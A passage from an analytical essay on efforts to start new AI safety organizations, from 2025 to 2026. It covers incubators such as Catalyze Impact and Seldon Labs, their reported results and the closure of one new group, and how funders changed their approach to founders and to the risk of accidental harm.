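In a 2025 essay defending founders, Kidd urged Open Philanthropy to publish a call for proposals aimed at new organizations, with examples of projects it would like to see. New organizations were technically eligible under its existing calls, but he thought its publicity emphasized individuals so much that founders could easily miss this. He also wanted career advisers such as 80,000 Hours to present founding an AI safety organization as a distinct career path.

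His main evidence was that applications to MATS were growing faster than the field. Applications to mentor were growing by a factor of 2.2 each year and applications to be a fellow by 1.8, but the number of working AI safety researchers was growing by only 1.25. If those rates held for four years, MATS would receive more than ten times as many fellow applications, and the field would have 2.4 times as many researchers.

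The gap has since been narrower. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, applications to MATS rose by about 50% and its offers by nearly 30%. Kidd hoped the field would become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growth of 25% a year would make it six times larger in that time, and 33% a year would make it ten times larger, so the bottom of his range requires only slightly faster growth. A hundredfold increase requires growth of 78% a year, which would leave each newcomer with little more than one experienced colleague to learn from.

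Kidd also accused grantmakers of restricting the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately. He accepted that restricting growth could be right in particular cases and did not name any in which it was wrong. Cotra's higher bar for founders partly supports his accusation, though her lack of time would have slowed new groups anyway. Kidd thought that people who worry about AI tend to be skeptical and risk-averse, which makes founders scarcer. If he is right, the warnings about accidental harm reached people who already tended to be cautious.

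Kidd disclosed an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and called the essay "a lot of hot takes". In reply, Nanda and Habryka questioned how good the new founders would be. Kidd had anticipated a different objection, that great founders succeed without help. He answered that without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow.

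### How an incubator works

An incubator tries to provide such connections on purpose. An early one for AI safety began with Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, a 2023 request for funding. The plan had five steps:

1. Catalyze recruits researchers with an idea for an organization, and generalists who have run projects or companies.
2. A panel of outside experts with differing opinions assesses the research ideas.
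3. For a month, participants attend online lectures and do assignments together, partly to find out who works well with whom.
4. They spend two months in London, where they settle on co-founders and start building their organizations with help from mentors.
5. They present their plans to donors who might provide the first funding.

Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program*, a later call for applications, also offered a stipend to participants who asked for one. The organization's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* invited donors to consider three to six proposals per round and gave roughly $50,000 to $300,000 as the useful range. Donors could choose proposals themselves or leave the decision to independent regrantors.

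Catalyze planned to judge research ideas by their path to impact, their room to grow and how promising the panel found them. None of these standards directly covers what would happen if a plan went wrong. In a separate list of risks, Catalyze rated it unlikely that it would help start a group that advanced AI capabilities more than safety. It planned to choose participants who cared about safety, help them vet investors and board members, and suggest charters that would make it legally harder to abandon their purpose. These precautions guard more against founders whose motives change than against Kulveit's case of a competent team with a sincere but mistaken plan.

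Kidd, who gave Catalyze $15,000, shared some of this concern and recommended an adviser experienced in judging research that could help both safety and capabilities. He also doubted that the field had enough senior researchers to lead many new groups, so he suggested a small pilot first. He was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, expected former MATS fellows to join the program, and had co-founded the office where Catalyze hoped to hold it.

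Catalyze had budgeted $635,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and planned a reduced version, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025. The results come from Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring* (2025) and from updates to its funding request:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applicants | More than 200 |
| Founders admitted | No published total |
| Organizations | 11 |
| Early money raised by three of them | Nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 |
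| Organizations still running | No published total |

Participants said the program had either made their organization possible or sped it up by an average of 11 months. They were guessing how long they would have taken alone, and they had reason to be grateful, so the figure is best read as a measure of satisfaction.

Finding a co-founder was one of the program's main purposes, but at least seven of the eleven organizations had only one founder when Catalyze Impact introduced them. Catalyze seems unlikely to have reached its target that three in five participants would find a partner through the program and still be working with that person four months later.

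Catalyze had also hoped that at least 30% of the organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year. Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, a copy of Catalyze's website from March 2026, gives a total of about 15 organizations, most of which had raised six or seven figures. This description is too broad to show whether Catalyze met the target. By then Catalyze was focusing on supporting founders individually.

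The money a group raises measures what donors think of it. One commenter on plans for an incubator agreed that an ideal world would have many more AI safety organizations, but said that helping people start them might not make this world better. The commenter expected the most valuable organizations to be among the hardest to create, so an incubator that made everything a little easier would mostly produce more groups doing popular work. The commenter also thought an incubator should not leave it to funders to judge whether a new group would help, since the incubator spends far more time with the founders.

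### A group that closed

Coordinal Research, one of the three organizations whose early funding Catalyze reported, has since wound down. During the pilot, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau worked on separate projects, Mehta with a different partner. After that partnership ended in late January 2025, Mehta joined Thibodeau to build software that would automate AI safety experiments. A researcher would describe a result to reproduce, and AI agents would write the code, run the experiment and report back. Mehta told Catalyze Impact that it was impossible to imagine Coordinal existing without the program.

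By Mehta's account, the main investment was $125,000, which after computing costs could not cover two salaries in the San Francisco area for more than six months. The two founders split in October 2025, and Mehta's next partnership ended the following January. A friend who tried the software could not figure out how to use it. Meanwhile, AI companies were building similar tools faster than a small outside group could. Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget in April 2026, citing too little research experience, and Mehta, already burned out, did not pursue it further.

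This was an ordinary failure. Coordinal carried some risk of speeding up AI, because Mehta had greatly improved the system's scores on a test of AI research tasks, and better automated research helps every AI company. But newer models soon matched or beat those scores, so Coordinal probably didn't speed anyone up. The field lost a small investment and about a year and a half of Mehta's work, close to the loss Hobbhahn had predicted from a failed group.

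Mehta concluded that a grant too small for the work may do net harm, because it keeps a founder trying without giving her enough to succeed. A grant of $25,000 can pay for a pilot with a clear end, but a founder who needs engineers and a lot of computing power might be better off with an early refusal.

No serious harm by the eleven original groups appears to be on public record, but some harm would be hard to detect. More Light, for example, protects people who challenge leading AI companies from the inside, and if it mishandled a case, the person harmed might have good reason to stay silent.

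### What other programs ask about harm

An accelerator is like an incubator but usually takes companies that already have a team, often in exchange for shares. Seldon Labs runs one for AI security companies. According to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, it offered investments of up to $500,000 to its second group. Six teams presented in April 2026, and Seldon listed Luthien among them. Luthien came out of Catalyze's pilot, so at least one of the eleven was still active 14 months later.

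The companies in Seldon's first group raised more than $10 million and sold services to the AI developers xAI and Anthropic. When asked what difference the accelerator had made, its co-founder Esben Kran credited it with at least $565,000 in direct investment and the success of one company's funding round. He thought its most important contribution was blocking an investor who, by his estimate, might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission within two years.

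Seldon acknowledged that some companies might drift away from safety, but expected that donors would still get competent teams building related tools, only with less impact. This treats the value of a company that drifts as near zero. But a skilled team that sells to leading AI developers could end up making their models more powerful, which would do more harm than good.

Halcyon Futures recruits accomplished people, makes grants, invests in companies and incubates new organizations. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that in two years it helped launch more than 20 organizations, which raised over $300 million. That is about $15 million each, far more than Catalyze's groups raised at first, though neither total measures harm. Much of the difference in fundraising may come from whom Halcyon chooses, since experienced leaders can often raise money without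 an incubator.

The Constellation Incubator, run by a research center in Berkeley, accepted people who had no settled idea. Constellation now offers a six-month residency to three to six teams, and requires a plan that they have tested with people who know the area. Applicants must explain how they tested it and provide references. This is close to 80,000 Hours' consultation rule, although Constellation asks for it mainly as a sign of a good plan. Anyone they consulted who foresees harm would at least have a chance to say so before the residency begins.

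Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, set much looser funding criteria. In TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*, he said he would write $100,000 checks for companies whose main aim was safe AI, "very broadly" defined. His examples included tools for business negotiation. He would not fund fully autonomous weapons, but few AI safety founders would propose them.

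Habryka distrusts most incubators. He said in a conversation Chen published that he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start one, usually because they had never done valuable work in the field they wanted to help. He made an exception for Chen's incubator, Surplus. His objection matters for downside risk as well as quality because, for example, someone who has never done policy work will struggle to tell a founder which mistakes would anger officials.

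### Whether for-profit status changes the risk

Surplus encourages founders to form companies and warns those who want to start a nonprofit that it will try to talk them out of it. It argues that companies quickly learn whether anyone values what they make, can raise more money, and can attract talent by offering shares. A company also has to close if nobody buys its product, which partly answers Bergal's worry about organizations that outlive their usefulness.

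However, customers protect only their own interests, so they will stop paying for a tool that doesn't work but may happily pay for one that speeds up AI. The test is even weaker for some of the companies Surplus has in mind, which would sell services to charities that spend donated money. Their income would show what those charities like, which is only indirect evidence of what does good.

Investors can make it harder for an organization to stop or change course. Seldon helped companies become public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as profit. That gives well-meaning directors some legal protection, but people still disagree about whether Anthropic, which has the same legal form, does more harm than good. Mehta found that investors mostly wanted security products, and that founders had to give up much of their safety vision to raise substantial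 funding.

Commercial interest and caution sometimes coincide. Thibodeau's original company planned to keep some of its research tools private, both to prevent misuse and to protect its advantage over competitors. TamperSec, another for-profit group from the pilot, makes tamper detection for AI hardware. According to Catalyze Impact, TamperSec sought $500,000 for a way to share the results of security tests without revealing how to carry out the attacks. Donors may have to fund such a precaution because buyers would not necessarily pay for it.

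### Why Charity Entrepreneurship stayed out

Charity Entrepreneurship, the best-known incubator in effective altruism, has helped people start charities in areas such as global health and animal welfare. It said it would not work on AI even with more money, and that donors had repeatedly offered to fund AI work. None of its staff considered AI the most important cause. Their reasons varied but were mostly forms of "epistemic scepticism", or doubt about how much anyone can know about such problems.

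It also pointed out that several other organizations had tried to incubate such projects. One of them, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, had already published an account of why it ended. Charity Entrepreneurship did not say that new AI safety groups would do harm, so its absence from the field is only weak support for the warnings. Its absence did leave AI safety founders without the movement's most experienced incubator. Alexandra Bos, who started Catalyze, had finished in roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship.

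### What funders did

Coefficient Giving has since done much of what Kidd asked. Its *Project Tailwind* called for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, arguing that no one was responsible for "critical, basic problems." Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* goes further and treats creating missing organizations as part of a grantmaker's job. The funder hopes to attract staff of leading AI companies, who would have more of the experience that Nanda thought founders needed.

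It has also become faster, at least for some people. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Mehta's refusal came about four months after talks began. A funder can rely on a famous mathematician's record for much of the vetting, so this kind of speed helps unknown founders very little.

Smaller funders have tried to reach them. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization, started making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026, and planned to increase its initial $400,000 tenfold. EA Funds argued that the supply of founders depends partly on how much people must risk to try, since most have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. It also wanted its Transformative AI Fund to consider ideas that funders had not thought of. This usefully complements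 Coefficient Giving's approach, under which a founder's idea may lose out because it isn't on the funder's list.

The new fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers decided in 2026 to step back. They closed it because donors had trusted their particular judgment, and they thought a new team should earn its own reputation. The departing head said that few others funded AI safety when the Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, but that several grantmakers now ran large programs for research, policy and career changes. He and his colleagues also thought they had more valuable things to do.

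They planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to the new fund as starting money. Lightcone Commons can support individuals, companies and groups that lobby, the kinds of grant that had caused the most legal difficulty at CEA. So the closing moved most of the fund's money toward people willing to take those legal risks. Applicants could wait longer for decisions during the change.

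Other funders became more cautious about advocacy. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked early "speculation grants" to all advocacy organizations, including about 25 that had been expecting money. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding. He was building a rival system at the time, and the fund may have had reasons he did not give. If his account is right, the shift toward new organizations has favored research and security companies over the campaign groups that funders already considered riskiest.

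### Why the change came

People starting new programs most often cite increased funding as their reason. Surplus called 2026 an excellent time to found a company because of the money expected from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Chen likewise told students who wanted to advise the new donors to start projects instead, because organizations and good ideas would be scarcer than money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, but employees usually have to wait several months after such an offering before selling, so most of this money is still only expected.

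The expectation cannot explain how the first programs began, because McCormick founded Halcyon and Bos proposed Catalyze in 2023, soon after FTX's collapse had made money scarcer. Catalyze gave much the same reason as Hobbhahn, the shortage of jobs at existing groups. Some of the change also came from newcomers who had learned to fund start-ups elsewhere and so did not need to abandon the caution of 2018. McCormick had been a partner in a venture capital firm, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, and Ralston came from Y Combinator.

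Shorter timelines, meaning earlier expected dates for very powerful AI, better explain Coefficient Giving's hurry. It formed a team to plan for shorter timelines, led by Claire Zabel, who in 2019 had suspected that lowering the bar for funding would be bad for the world. If powerful AI may arrive within a few years, a founder who first spends three years gaining experience could be too late. There is also less time to repair a mistake or for people to forget it, so urgency is a better argument for quick decisions than for weak screening.

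Coefficient Giving also has more people to make those decisions. In 2023 Cotra was its only specialist in technical safety grants, and by August 2026 about 70 staff worked on AI safety. The larger staff could recruit founders as well as answer applications. But Muehlhauser was still short of grantmakers that year, so the growth in staff probably did more to make the change possible than to cause it.

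There is little evidence that funders changed their minds about accidental harm. No funder has published a finding that the 2018 warnings were exaggerated. Funders now talk more about what will go wrong if nobody starts the organizations the field lacks, and that concern can justify taking more risks even if each project is as dangerous as before.
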